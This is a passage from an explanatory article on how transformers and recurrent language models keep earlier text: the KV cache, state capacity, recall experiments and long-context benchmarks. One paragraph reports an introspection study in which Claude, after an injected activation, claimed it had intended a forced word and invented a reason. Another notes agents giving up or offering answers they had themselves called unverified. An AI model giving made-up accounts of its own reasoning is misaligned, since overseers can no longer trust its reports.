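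A computer can therefore combine neighbouring tokens in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and finish 1,024 tokens in about ten rounds. The same method works for the models based on linear attention, because their updates are also linear in the state. These models avoid the gradient problem less completely, because the learning signal along the state shrinks by the decay factor at each token, as it does along an LSTM's cell.

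Zhoubian and colleagues classify the key-value cache as short-term memory and these compact states as long-term memory, because the cache keeps each token in detail but becomes too large, whereas a recurrent state can carry some influence from very early text without using more memory. "Long-term" here refers only to how far back a state can reach, not to how accurately it keeps the earlier text.

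### Does anything persist between tokens?

People often disagree about whether a transformer has any internal state between one token and the next. Some say the cache only saves time, because the model could process the text again without it and give the same answer, so only the text persists. Others reply that the model reads stored results of earlier computation when it processes each new token, and that these results are a state.

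Pakniyat's proof shows that the model can rebuild the cache from the text. To do so, it must recompute the key and value vectors of every earlier token in every layer, and the new token then reads them exactly as it would have read the stored copies. Nostalgebraist describes each token as writing to a block of memory in every layer and reading what earlier tokens wrote there. Processing the tokens one at a time is the same computation as processing them all together.

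DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash does both. It saves the global cache for reuse in later requests. To save space, it doesn't always keep the cache of recent tokens, and it rebuilds any missing part from the text. An exact rebuild would have to go back one window of tokens for every layer, because each layer's entries depend on a window of entries in the layer below. The lab found that reprocessing only the last window was almost as good.

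The text and the weights determine the cache, so it can't contain a fact or a choice that they don't. Suppose a model agrees to think of a number between 1 and 100 but doesn't write one down. If its cache represents a number, that number follows from the conversation so far, and the model would arrive at it again if it reprocessed the conversation (apart from rounding errors). A random choice enters when the model picks its next token, and that token becomes part of the text. In the guessing game that Mozer and colleagues played with Gemini 3, the choice of 42 was in the model's written reasoning, so it could last only as long as that reasoning stayed in the input.

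The cache also leaves out some of the earlier computation. In each layer, a token can read only what earlier tokens stored in that layer. Early layers therefore read results that have had little processing, while late layers read much richer results but have little computation left to use them. According to nostalgebraist, this restriction exists to allow parallel training. If the first layer could read the last layer's results for earlier tokens, each token would have to wait until the previous one had gone through the whole network. Mozer and colleagues blame the same restriction for the mistakes about Fred and the bank.

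### Evidence that later tokens use earlier results

A model that can read earlier results may not rely on them. In Tang and colleagues' test with seven boxes, the model didn't seem to keep a running inventory. A direct test of whether a model relies on stored results has to change those results without changing the text.

Tao, Jin and Zhao (2026), in *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?*, gave one model another's cache. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base has had only its initial training on text, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash is the same model after further training. Both read the same list of records, each pairing two single-token items, and an instruction to reply with only the item paired with a given one. With its own cache, the base model usually restated the question, and it scored 0%. With the cache that the further-trained model had computed from the same text, it got 91.15% right when the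 text was about 2,000 tokens long and 35.42% when it was about 32,000.

The base model's weights and the text were the same in both conditions, so the improvement came from the other model's processing of that text. The base model's 0% score doesn't show that it couldn't find the items, because it wasn't answering in the required form. The borrowed cache probably helped partly by passing on the other model's processing of the instruction, but that is still earlier computation that the base model didn't get from the words alone.

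A borrowed cache could change which fact a model used to answer an ordinary question. One question asked where a man's father had died, and the text linked Washington with the father and St. Louis with the son. A later version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered Washington with its own cache and St. Louis with its predecessor's. On ordinary text, however, predictions from the two caches differed by only about 3 to 4 points at every length up to 32,000 tokens, on a scale from 0 to 100 where 0 means identical. On the record task, the difference grew from about 3 points at 512 tokens to 31 at 32,000. Tao and colleagues suggest that nearby words and grammar are enough to keep predictions of ordinary text stable, whereas the model can get an arbitrary record only from the cache.

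Oomerjee, Fountas and colleagues (2025), in *Bottlenecked Transformers*, added a small second transformer that rewrote part of the cache each time the model finished a line of its reasoning. It rewrote the entries for that line and for the earlier tokens the line had attended to most, and left the visible text unchanged. Scores on seven sets of mathematics problems improved, by up to 6.6 percentage points. This is weaker evidence that an ordinary transformer relies on its cached results, because the added network was trained for the job and did extra computation. It does show that changing those results alone can change the answers.

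In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested whether a model consults its earlier activity when it judges its own output. They showed Claude a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but forced the reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". When they asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident. In other trials, they added a pattern representing "bread" to the model's internal activity at positions before the forced reply. The model then often said it had intended the word and made up a reason for it.

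Adding the same pattern only while the model was reading the follow-up question had no similar effect, so the model was not more inclined to approve of "bread" simply because the idea was active when it answered. It seems to have compared the forced word with its earlier activity, which represented what it had been preparing to say. The text contained no trace of that altered activity. The effect was strongest in Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, weaker in other Claude models, and unreliable even in the best ones. It also depended on adding the pattern in layers slightly past the middle of the network.

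## How much a fixed-size state can hold

A fixed-size state can record only a limited amount of text, whatever its update rule. Suppose a network has to read 1,000 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 and then repeat them. Each token takes log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits to record, so the whole list takes about 15,600 bits. A state of 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each has 16,384 bits, which is enough for this list but for no more than 1,049 such tokens.

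Beyond that point, the network cannot reproduce every list. A list of 1,100 random tokens takes about 17,170 bits to store, so there are far more possible lists than possible states. Many lists must then leave the network in the same state, and it produces the same continuation for all of them. It can therefore reproduce at most one list in 2^787. Training can't help, because a random list contains nothing that a network could have learned in advance.

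Ordinary text needs far less room because much of it is predictable. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, trained a transformer with about 340 million parameters on web text. Its average loss on most tokens was 2.39 nats, or about 3.4 bits, whereas a random token from its 32,000-token vocabulary takes 15 bits. With an ideal code based on that model, a 16,384-bit state could hold nearly 5,000 tokens of such text. A network also doesn't have to keep the whole text, only what later predictions depend on. But Chen and colleagues found that the information one half of a passage gives about the other keeps growing with the passage's length, so a fixed state should eventually fall short on ordinary text too. How soon depends on how efficiently a trained network uses its state.

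### What trained states held

In 2023, Simran Arora and colleagues introduced a test called multi-query associative recall. The model reads a series of random pairs, each made up of a key token and a value token, then sees some of the keys again and has to give the value paired with each. Wen, Dang and Lyu (2025), in *RNNs Are Not Transformers (Yet)*, recount that a broad family of early state-space models did worse than transformers on this kind of recall. They also cite a comparison of 7-billion-parameter models in which Mamba and Mamba-2 were much worse than a transformer trained on the same data at looking up entries in a phone book only about 1,000 tokens long.

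Lindqvist and Orvieto used the test to measure capacity. Their vocabulary had 4,096 possible keys and 4,096 possible values, so a pair carries at most 24 bits, and a state of 1,024 16-bit numbers has room for over 680 pairs. Their trained linear-attention models retrieved about 32 pairs with a state of that size. The ratio of roughly one pair per 32 numbers also held for states of 256 and 4,096 numbers. Increasing the parameter count from 0.27 million to 4.4 million without enlarging the state made little difference.

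Much of the shortfall comes from interference between values whose key vectors overlap. The models with 1,024-number states had four heads with 16-entry key vectors, and at most 16 vectors of that length can be at right angles to each other. If a head stores more than 16 pairs, some of their keys must overlap. Accuracy fell smoothly as the number of pairs grew, as expected if each new pair slightly blurred the others. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes this interference as the central weakness of linear attention. Transformers, which store each token separately, solved every setting of the test, though at this width they would have to cache 128 numbers per token.

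Copying tests the same limit without keys. According to Wen and colleagues, Samy Jelassi and colleagues proved in 2024 that a recurrent network with a fixed amount of memory can't repeat arbitrarily long sequences, while a shallow transformer can. Lindqvist and Orvieto adapted the copying task for linear attention. The network reads a list of random tokens and a marker, then must reproduce the list, given the correct previous token at each step. They froze the state during reproduction, so the score measures only what the state kept from the first reading. Small models got about one token right for every 30 numbers of state.

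They then enlarged a single layer to match one in their language models, with a state of roughly 130,000 numbers. The layer had to copy 4,096 random tokens or retrieve 4,096 pairs. Plain linear attention copied 91.4% of the tokens, and the delta rule, which corrects the value already stored under a key, copied 90.4%. The delta rule also retrieved 3,442 of the pairs, close to the 3,600 predicted from the smaller tests. Kimi Delta Attention, which adds a separate decay for each entry of the key vector, copied only 48.5% with the same state size. It had not learned to keep many of its decay factors close to 1, so it kept erasing what it had stored.

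### Room that ordinary training leaves unused

These layers learned to retrieve thousands of items because they were trained only to do that. To see what language models learn from ordinary text, Lindqvist and Orvieto gave two of their 340-million-parameter models the same passage of web text twice in a row. DeltaNet, the recurrent model, uses the delta rule. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted the next token in the second copy.

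| Training | Passage length | Transformer | DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 2,048 tokens | 95.4% | 56% |
| Ordinary text | 4,096 tokens | 33% | about 50% |
| Ordinary text, then copying | 4,096 tokens | 100% | 99.8% |

DeltaNet scores about 50% on such text without having seen the passage before, so at 4,096 tokens the first copy barely helped it. The transformer did badly there for a different reason, which was that the second copy ran past the 4,096-token window it had trained on. After training on copying, DeltaNet reproduced the passage almost perfectly with a state of the same size, so the state had enough room, but ordinary training had not taught the network to use it. More copying training took it to 98% on passages of 16,384 tokens. However, copying training lowered next-token accuracy on passages without an earlier copy from 49.4% to 22.4%.

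Ordinary text probably requires exact recall too rarely for a network to learn it. Lindqvist and Orvieto found that 1.7% of tokens complete a rare word pair seen earlier in the same text. On other tokens, the four linear-attention models had about the same loss as the transformer. The difference was largest when a rare token reappeared at least 512 tokens after its first mention, with the same token before it. In those cases, the transformer gave the right token about 1.7 to 2.3 times the probability that the linear-attention models did.

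Training can give these tokens more weight without enlarging the state. Over the last fifth of training, Lindqvist and Orvieto repeated some earlier sentences later in the same text and gave more weight in the loss to tokens that a longer context made easier to predict. Across the four linear-attention models, accuracy at extracting facts from documents rose by an average of 18.5 percentage points, while average perplexity on two text collections rose by 2.0. One model trained this way from the start reached 48.9% on extraction, close to the 52.1% of a transformer with ordinary training. The same method also improves the transformer, so the comparison shows how much capacity the recurrent models had left unused, not that they are equal to transformers.

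Whole layers of memory can also go almost unused. In *ANCHOR*, William, Li and colleagues (2026) converted Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer transformer, into a model whose layers each attend to recent tokens and keep a fixed-size memory of older ones. Switching off memory updates in 26 layers left perplexity at about 10, although those layers held more than 80% of the 201 MB of memory. Switching them off in the other six raised perplexity to 488. Perplexity might not reflect the loss of a few details, but when the researchers removed the memory one layer at a time in a recall test on 32,000 tokens, the same six layers mattered and the rest contributed almost nothing.

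### Deciding whether a graph is a tree

Wen and colleagues showed that limited storage can also prevent a network from reasoning, even when it writes out its intermediate steps. Their example is the classic problem of deciding whether a graph, a set of points joined by edges, is a tree. A tree has exactly one path between any two points, so it has no loops or disconnected parts. The model reads the edges one at a time and has to answer yes or no.

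A transformer can solve the problem by writing out a search that follows edges from a starting point, backs up at dead ends, and checks for loops and points it never reaches. At every step, it has to look up which edges meet at the current point. A transformer can use attention to find them in the cache, but a recurrent network has already read the edges and can consult only its state, and it fails at this look-up.

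The proof uses graphs with two hubs and a row of other points, each attached to one hub or the other. The last edge joins two neighbours in the row. If they are attached to different hubs, this edge connects the graph into a single tree, and if they share a hub, it creates a loop and leaves the graph in two pieces. The last edge could join any neighbouring pair, so before the network reads it, its state has to record whether the two points in each pair share a hub. With 1,000 points in the row, that takes 999 bits. If the state has fewer, two different graphs lead to the same state, and for some last edge the network must get one of them wrong.

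No amount of written reasoning can recover the lost input, because a recurrent network computes all of its reasoning from the state. A transformer can still attend to the edges while it reasons. Written reasoning does give a recurrent network useful extra computation. Wen and colleagues prove that, under a widely believed assumption in complexity theory, recurrent networks that write out their reasoning can solve some problems that they can't solve otherwise.

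Two additions restore the missing look-up. In one, the network writes a search pattern, and a program finds the matching piece of the original text and appends it to the network's input. The other adds a single transformer layer on top of the recurrent network. Wen and colleagues prove that, with either addition, a recurrent network of fixed size can solve any problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, provided that it writes out enough steps. Recurrence itself therefore does not prevent the reasoning, but both additions keep the input outside the fixed-size state, either as searchable text or in the added layer's cache.

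Wen and colleagues also trained small Mamba models and transformers, with 0.5 to 2 million parameters, on graphs of 16, 32 and 64 points. Neither kind learned the task without written reasoning. With it, Mamba's accuracy fell steeply as the graphs grew and stayed below the transformers'. All the models became almost perfect when they could search the text, and Mamba with one transformer layer did as well as a transformer. The theorem can't be the cause of these results, although they follow its pattern, because a 64-point graph of this kind requires only 61 bits, which fit into four 16-bit numbers. The Mamba models must have had enough room for the graph but failed to learn how to use it.

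Wen and colleagues used real questions to test the effect of text length separately from the difficulty of retrieval. They compared Phi-1.5, a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters, with a Mamba model and a hybrid model of similar size trained to imitate it. They chose 350 questions that all three models answered correctly when shown only the two relevant Wikipedia paragraphs. Adding up to six other paragraphs in random order lowered every model's accuracy, and Mamba's most. The hybrid, which had just four attention layers, held up much better. When the relevant paragraphs always came last, the extra text made little difference to any model.

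### One item among a million tokens

*History Replays Itself* (Schmidhuber, 2026) reports that Gated DeltaNet, a linear-attention model that combines the delta rule with a decay, scored an average of 1.7% on six retrieval tasks at one million tokens. The paper also reports a way to raise this average to 70.3% without further training. The tasks come from RULER, a set of tests in which a model must find items such as numbers hidden in long texts.

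Limited capacity can't fully explain the 1.7%, because a seven-digit number takes only about 23 bits. *DeltaTTT* (2026) tested a similar model at shorter lengths, and its results suggest that the surrounding text contributes. The model was a Gated DeltaNet with 563 million parameters that could also attend to the last 512 tokens. The table shows how often it found a single hidden item.

| Hidden item | Text of 4,000 tokens | Text of 32,000 tokens |
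|---|---|---|
| Number in repeated filler sentences | 100% | 98.8% |
| Number in natural text | 76.0% | 5.0% |
| Long random identifier in natural text | 17.6% | 1.4% |

Storing a number takes as many bits in repeated filler as in natural text. Filler adds little new information to the state, but natural text keeps adding names, facts and topics that compete with the number for space.

Schmidhuber's addition, NoteBank, stores some information outside the state. As the model reads, before any question arrives, NoteBank selects some passages and saves them as text. It uses the model's internal activity to choose the passages and to label them for later retrieval. When a question comes, NoteBank uses the same kind of activity to look up relevant passages and runs them through the model again, which Schmidhuber calls replay. In the key story, the network would reread the sentence about the drawer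 when the question came, so its state would have to carry the location over only a few tokens. Arora and colleagues' double reading had a similar effect, but it repeated the whole document.

With NoteBank, accuracy did not decline significantly between 4,000 and a million tokens. NoteBank added at most 0.025% to the computation, and its stored material was about 1/2,600 the size of the full cache in a transformer of the same width and depth. At that ratio, the stored material would take up about 50 MB for the 32-layer transformer whose cache takes up 131 GB at a million tokens.

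NoteBank still has to choose passages in advance, and a number hidden in an essay is easier to pick out than an ordinary-looking sentence that later matters. In the key story, the sentence about the drawer looks much like those about the dinner party. Schmidhuber also reports gains on LongBench and MemoryAgentBench, whose questions are more varied than RULER's, so the method doesn't seem to depend entirely on conspicuous items.

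### Better update rules and other places to store text

Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Sepp Hochreiter, Schmidhuber's co-inventor of the LSTM, work on making the fixed-size state itself more reliable. Their paper, *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention*, introduces KronLSTM, a recurrent model with a matrix as its state. The delta rule corrects the whole value stored under a key vector, whereas KronLSTM measures one number, the strength of the link between a particular key and value, and moves it towards a target. The resulting change to any other stored pair is proportional to the overlap of the two keys multiplied by the overlap of the two values, so if either overlap is zero, the other pair's link keeps its strength.

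Suppose that the matrix links the umbrella to the box with a strength of 1, and the network then stores that the door key is in the drawer. Let the vectors for the two objects have a dot product of 0.6, and let the vectors for box and drawer be at right angles. Under the delta rule, the umbrella's link to the box falls to 0.64. Under KronLSTM's rule, it stays at 1. (Both rules also give the umbrella a false link of 0.6 to the drawer.)

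KronLSTM's more selective rule makes it harder to replace a fact. If the door key was in the box and moves to the drawer, the delta rule replaces the box with the drawer. KronLSTM's rule adds a link to the drawer but keeps the link to the box, so a look-up returns both. To clear the old location, the network has to write the old pair again with a target of zero or let the state decay in that direction.

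The new rule also does not raise the limit set by the counting argument. Hartl and colleagues show that with a 64 by 64 matrix, it can store up to 4,096 separate links exactly, whereas the delta rule can store 64 whole values. Each of those values consists of 64 numbers, so the total is 4,096 in both cases. In tests on models with 1.5 billion parameters, they found KronLSTM competitive with other recurrent models and often better, especially on long texts.

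Lindqvist and Orvieto's results suggest that such gains come from using the state better. They compared update rules in small models, though not KronLSTM's rule, and found that states of equal size stored similar amounts. The models differed in how quickly they learned and which tokens they kept. The rankings also change from test to test. Kimi Delta Attention was the worst of six at copying random tokens, but a 130-million-parameter model of this type in *Dual DeltaNet* (2026) found a number in 4,096 tokens of repeated filler 52.8% of the time, compared with 3.4% for a version of Mamba-3.

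A third approach keeps many fixed-size states. *DART* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from Mamba-2 and divides the text into chunks of, for example, 256 tokens. Mamba-2 computes what each chunk adds to its state and merges it into a running total. DART also saves each chunk's contribution separately. For every new token, it derives a key and a value from each saved contribution and uses softmax attention to choose among the chunks. Each saved contribution has to represent only one chunk, however long the text is. Qian and colleagues report much better recall than Mamba-2, with a cache that grows with every chunk but is 75% smaller than that of a comparable attention model.

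As the people who build recurrent models say, the counting argument doesn't rule out long memory in a recurrent network. It applies only to what the state has to hold, and NoteBank and DART avoid it by storing material outside the state. Both of the remedies that Wen and colleagues give for the limit in their theorem also add a store that the network can search. None of this work shows that a fixed-size state alone is enough for exact recall from texts of any length.

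Better update rules and training could still greatly increase how much a layer stores before it reaches that limit. A phone book of random ten-digit numbers takes about 33 bits per entry, so a layer with a state of 130,000 16-bit values has room for about 63,000 entries, ignoring names. At the rate that Lindqvist and Orvieto's trained layers reached, it would hold about 1,600. A more efficient update rule could add tens of thousands of entries, but a phone book with more than 63,000 would have to be stored somewhere else.

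## What long-context tests show about use of earlier text

A transformer with a whole phone book in its cache may still fail to find the right entry or to use it correctly. Long-context tests measure how often that happens. They differ most in how much of the text the right answer depends on, which ranges from a single sentence to almost every word.

### Long Range Arena

Long Range Arena, which Yi Tay and colleagues at Google published in 2020, was for several years the usual way to compare architectures on long inputs. It has six classification tasks on sequences of about 1,000 to 16,000 symbols, and few of them resemble ordinary reading. In one, the network evaluates a deeply nested expression of operations on digits. In another, it reads a film review one character at a time and decides whether it is favourable.

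In the hardest task, Path-X, the network has to decide whether one of several dashed curves in a picture joins two dots. It receives the picture as a single line of 16,384 pixels, so vertically adjacent pixels are 128 steps apart. The transformer and all the variants Tay and colleagues tried that need less computation did no better than guessing. In 2021, Albert Gu, Karan Goel and Christopher Ré reached 88% on Path-X with S4, a state-space model that led to Mamba. S4 also had the best scores on the other five tasks.

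*Never Train from Scratch* (Amos, Berant and Gupta, 2023) found that S4's advantage over transformers came mostly from how the networks were trained, which weakens the earlier evidence that a recurrent state handles long inputs better than attention does. The networks in the earlier comparisons had started from random weights and learned only from labelled examples. Amos and colleagues first trained each network to reconstruct missing parts of the same sequences, using no extra data, and then trained it on the labels. With this pretraining, ordinary transformers matched S4, and the remaining gaps between architectures were very small. S4's carefully designed starting values, which help it keep a long history, became mostly redundant.

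Much of S4's lead therefore came from a head start in learning which symbols to combine. Language models get far more pretraining than these networks did, so a comparison without pretraining is a poor guide to how language models perform. *On the Locality Bias and Results in the Long Range Arena* (2025) attributes most of the accuracy on the benchmark to short-range dependencies. A high score proves that a network can learn to turn thousands of symbols into one decision. But the answer on Path-X is a single bit, and no task requires the network to reproduce a particular item, so a network could do well on all six tasks and still be unable to remember where a key is.

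### Removing distant text

A direct way to test whether a language model uses distant text is to remove it. Sun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) did this in *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* with the Routing Transformer, which has 490 million parameters and a window of 8,192 tokens. To save computation, most of its layers attend only to nearby tokens. The top two can also attend to tokens with similar content at any distance.

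Sun and colleagues tested the model on text from books published before 1919. Its overall perplexity stopped improving beyond about 2,000 tokens of preceding text. The table shows how text further back affected particular kinds of prediction.

| What the model had to predict | Effect of text more than 2,000 tokens back |
|---|---|
| All tokens | No visible gain |
| Rare tokens | Perplexity fell from about 1,200 to 1,180 with 5,000 tokens, then rose again |
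| The later pieces of a word split into several tokens | Small gain up to 5,000 tokens |
| Tokens that had last appeared more than 2,000 tokens back | Steady gain up to 8,000 tokens |
| An exact copy of an earlier sequence | No gain |
| Which of six 128-token passages comes next | No gain |

Most of the gains came from fiction and from books that tell one continuous story. The model also learned a few simple patterns. In one novel, it predicted the heading "Chapter V" 2,300 tokens after the previous heading, "Chapter IV". Changing the earlier heading to "Chapter V" raised the loss on the later numeral by more than 10, making that numeral over 20,000 times less probable.

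Shuffling the distant text, or replacing it with text from another book, had almost no effect on overall perplexity as long as the last 2,000 tokens stayed intact. Shuffled text gave slightly better predictions than the original. Khandelwal and colleagues had earlier found that word order beyond about the last 50 tokens also had almost no effect on an LSTM's predictions.

Hu and colleagues' tests on whole books showed that newer transformers get more from distant text. The earlier model's inability to exploit a repeated sequence was also specific to that model, since Lindqvist and Orvieto's smaller transformer predicted nearly all of a passage it had read 2,048 tokens earlier. The finding that the gains are unevenly distributed has held up better. Fang and colleagues, using a more recent model, also found that only a small share of tokens depends strongly on distant text.

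Ablation removes distant text and checks whether the model's predictions get worse. If they do, the model was probably using that text. Unlike the question-answering tests that have largely replaced it, ablation can detect this use without a question about the text. Its weakness is that the result is usually an average over many tokens that the model could predict without the distant text.

### Finding one sentence

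In 2023, Greg Kamradt popularised the needle-in-a-haystack test. He put a sentence about eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park into a long series of essays, then asked models for the best thing to do in San Francisco. He varied the depth of the sentence and the amount of text around it.

If a model gives the right answer at every depth, the sentence persisted, the model found it, and it affected the answer. This meets all three conditions, but only for that sentence, since the model could have ignored the essays completely. The test is also easy, because the sentence doesn't belong in the essays and the question repeats its words.

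RULER, which Cheng-Ping Hsieh and colleagues at NVIDIA published in 2024, keeps the adjustable length of the needle test and adds harder tasks. It has 13 tasks in four categories.

| Category | Tasks | What the model does | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 8 | Finds one or more hidden items, sometimes among similar ones | One or a few sentences |
| Tracing | 1 | Follows a chain such as "X1 = 12345", "X2 = X1" and lists every name with that value | Several linked sentences |
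| Aggregation | 2 | Lists the most common words | The whole text |
| Question answering | 2 | Answers from the relevant paragraphs among irrelevant ones | One or more paragraphs |

Hsieh and colleagues found that models of the time did almost perfectly on the plain needle test, but only about half still performed satisfactorily on RULER at 32,000 tokens. The average over the 13 tasks can also hide failures, since a model that was perfect at retrieval and failed everything else would score 62%. Schmidhuber's reported average for NoteBank covers only the first row of the table.

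Mai and Attia (2025), in *HELM Long Context*, describe a harder kind of retrieval called multi-round co-reference resolution. The model receives a long artificial conversation in which the user has made the same request several times, such as "write a poem about tapirs". It must then reproduce one of those poems, say the second, with a given random string in front. Matching the word "tapirs" finds all the poems, so the model must also use their order. The score is zero if the random string is missing, and otherwise depends on how closely the reply matches the original poem.

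### The middle of the text

In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu, Lin and colleagues reported that the position of relevant information in a model's input can matter as much as whether it is there. They gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. They also had models look up entries in a long list of keys and values. Accuracy was often highest when the relevant item was at the beginning or the end. With 20 documents and the answer in the middle, GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse than with no documents.

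The documents were inside the window in every case, so the failure was in accessing or using them. The paper became one of the most cited reasons to distrust long contexts, and several groups have since repeated the test on newer models.

McKinnon (2025), in *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered simple factual questions accurately wherever the fact was in the text, even when the text almost filled the context window. *BERAG* (2026) found that position did matter for models that answer questions about images using retrieved documents. The models answered the same 256 questions with the relevant document at different places in a list of 20. The older model, Qwen2-VL, did poorly when that document was between fifth and twelfth. The newer Qwen3-VL scored higher overall but still did much better when it was in the first four places.

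Some of the disagreement may be noise. Parapar (2026) repeated these experiments with many samples of questions in *Lost in the Evidence?* and found that a small sample can hide or exaggerate the effect of order. With 256 questions, a score near 50% is uncertain by about 6 points either way. Comparisons between positions are more reliable when every position is tested with the same questions.

The broadest evidence comes from *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026). It repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings on 20 models, released by eight developers between July 2024 and September 2026. It fitted a trend to the size of each effect over time and classed a finding as expired if the trend had dropped to a fifth of the original effect or less. For example, a 20-point gap between the ends and the middle of a text would count as expired once it fell to 4 points.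 By September 2026, 22 findings had expired, including models' difficulty with facts in the middle of long texts. Another 17 had weakened, and 11 had persisted or grown stronger.

"Language models lose facts in the middle" is no longer a safe general statement about current models. That judgment rests on the overall trend, so the finding can still hold for individual models, possibly including Qwen3-VL. Retrieval also remains unreliable in some recent systems. TechNode's *ByteDance researchers identify cause of inconsistent long-context retrieval in DeepSeek models* (2026) reports that a ByteDance team traced the inconsistency in DeepSeek's models to a particular mechanism.

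### Questions that share no words with the text

A model can pass a needle test largely by matching words. If the needle is "The key is in the drawer" and the question is "Where is the key?", attention can find the sentence by matching "key". If the question is instead "Where should I look if I'm locked out?", the sentence still has the answer but shares no useful words with the question.

Modarressi and colleagues built *NoLiMa* (2025) from needles of this kind. One needle says that a character called Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To find the sentence, the model first has to connect the opera house with Dresden, where it is located. Either the stored entry for the opera house must already contain information about Dresden, or processing the question must activate information about the opera house.

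Modarressi and colleagues tested 12 models that could accept at least 128,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, ten of them were less than half as accurate as on short texts, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. The same models could handle the plain needle test at those lengths, so passing it was weak evidence that a model could answer questions phrased differently from the text.

The difficulty also affects ordinary search, not just attention. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) applied a search system to texts based on NoLiMa, ranking each line by its similarity to the question and passing the best matches to a language model. With two needles in a text of a million characters, the system had to return 920 lines, or about 217,000 characters, before it had found both, so the language model still had to read more than a fifth of the text.

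### Several conditions and the whole text

Needle questions become harder when the model can identify the right passage only by checking a rule. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, gave models a list of about 26,000 random words (128,000 tokens) and asked for a run of consecutive words that met certain conditions. In the easier tasks, each word in the run has to begin with, end with or contain particular letters, while in the harder ones the words have to be in alphabetical order.

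The tests covered Anthropic's Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and three models with public weights, MiniMax 2.7, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.5. The table gives the accuracy of each of the first three with high reasoning effort, and the best score among the three models with public weights.

| Task | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find five words that fit the letter rules | 87% | 95% | 93% | 76% |
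| List every such run (there is only one) | 99% | 93% | 59% | 73% |
| The same, after changing a quarter of all words to fit one rule each | 7% | 5% | 1% | 2% |
| Find five words in alphabetical order | 97% | 62% | 43% | 8% |
| The same, with eight near-misses scattered through the list | 1% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| The same, with the near-misses close to the right run | 98% | 70% | 64% | 10% |
| Find the longest run in alphabetical order | 23% | 12% | 2% | 2% |

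The second row has the same right answer as the first. The only difference is that the model now has to rule out all other runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 34 points. (Opus 4.6 appears to gain, but only because it refused to answer some of the questions in the first row.)

The last row comes closest to testing use of the whole text, because swapping two words anywhere in the list could create a longer run. A short program could solve the task in one pass by remembering only the current run and the longest one so far, which would fit in even a small fixed-size state. The models failed even with the whole list available, which suggests that they had trouble checking the list rather than storing it.

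The models had to do much of that checking without writing it down, because they could write at most 16,000 tokens, including reasoning, and copying the list once would take 128,000. Running out of tokens was the main cause of failure. With a limit of 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.4's score at finding five words in order rose from 62% to 92%. The score fell to 10% when Jain and Velingker then used shorter words, so that a list of 128,000 tokens held 60,000 words instead of 26,000. Length in tokens is evidently a poor measure of how much searching a text requires.

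With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 still found 96% of the runs that fit the letter rules, but only 2% of those in alphabetical order. Jain and Velingker suggest that models easily represent facts about one word but have more trouble representing how each word relates to the next. When the models were wrong, even the first word of their answer was wrong, so they had failed to find the run, not just to copy it. But in some cases, the written reasoning of the open-weight models shows that they reached the right place, expressed uncertainty, and then repeated the same line until they ran out of tokens.

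Adding eight near-misses lowered Opus 4.6 from 97% to 1%, but this result deserves some caution. Each near-miss is a run of five sorted words with two neighbours in the middle swapped. A random list of 26,000 words should already contain over 400 such runs by chance, so it's strange that eight more had such a large effect. The way Jain and Velingker planted them may matter more than their number. In lists made from real documents, the scattered near-misses did much less harm, lowering Opus 4.6 from 61% to 49% and leaving GPT-5.4 at 36%.

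These results will also become outdated quickly. OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6 models, and in Queen and Zou's study, most findings about language models had faded or shrunk substantially within 15 months. The performance gap between finding one marked item and checking a whole list will probably outlast the particular scores.

### Long searches

In the tests so far, the text is complete before the question is asked. A model that works as an agent produces much of its own context. To answer a hard question using the web, it searches, reads pages, reasons and searches again, and all of this accumulates in its context window. Engineers call the loss of accuracy as the window fills "context rot".

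*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied context rot in GLM-4.7, GLM-5.0, Qwen3.5-397B and MiniMax-M2.5 on three sets of search questions. It excluded closed models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 because their makers hide the reasoning. Accuracy dropped sharply as searches grew longer, but the models rarely filled their context windows of 200,000 to 256,000 tokens. Before that point, they gave up or offered a wrong answer that they had described as unverified in their reasoning.

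Hard questions lead to long searches, so some of that drop would appear even if a full window did no harm. Xia and colleagues therefore ran every question five times and looked at failures on questions that the model usually got right. Giving up was common among those failures too. The models quit more often when a search was longer or when a larger share of its earlier steps had made no progress, and each pattern held when the other factor was similar.

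Changing the context gives stronger evidence. The table compares the ordinary method, which keeps the full history, with the best alternative for each model on BrowseComp, a set of hard web questions. One alternative periodically replaces the history with a summary, and the other gives parts of the work to helper agents that return only their conclusions.

| Model and method | Correct | Gave up, or wrong and unsure | No answer before the limit | Searches and page visits |
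|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, full history | 35.0% | 53.4% | 0% | 21.7 |
| Qwen3.5, helper agents | 54.0% | 6.4% | 30.4% | 57.4 |
| GLM-4.7, full history | 33.8% | 58.2% | 0% | 27.7 |
| GLM-4.7, summaries | 49.0% | 1.4% | 41.6% | 62.8 |

Removing old material made the models keep going, and they found more answers. They also did more than twice as much searching, so the gain may come more from searching longer than from better reading of what they had found. Simply telling the models to continue made almost no difference. Qwen3.5's rate of giving up or answering unsurely went from 53.4% to 53.0%.

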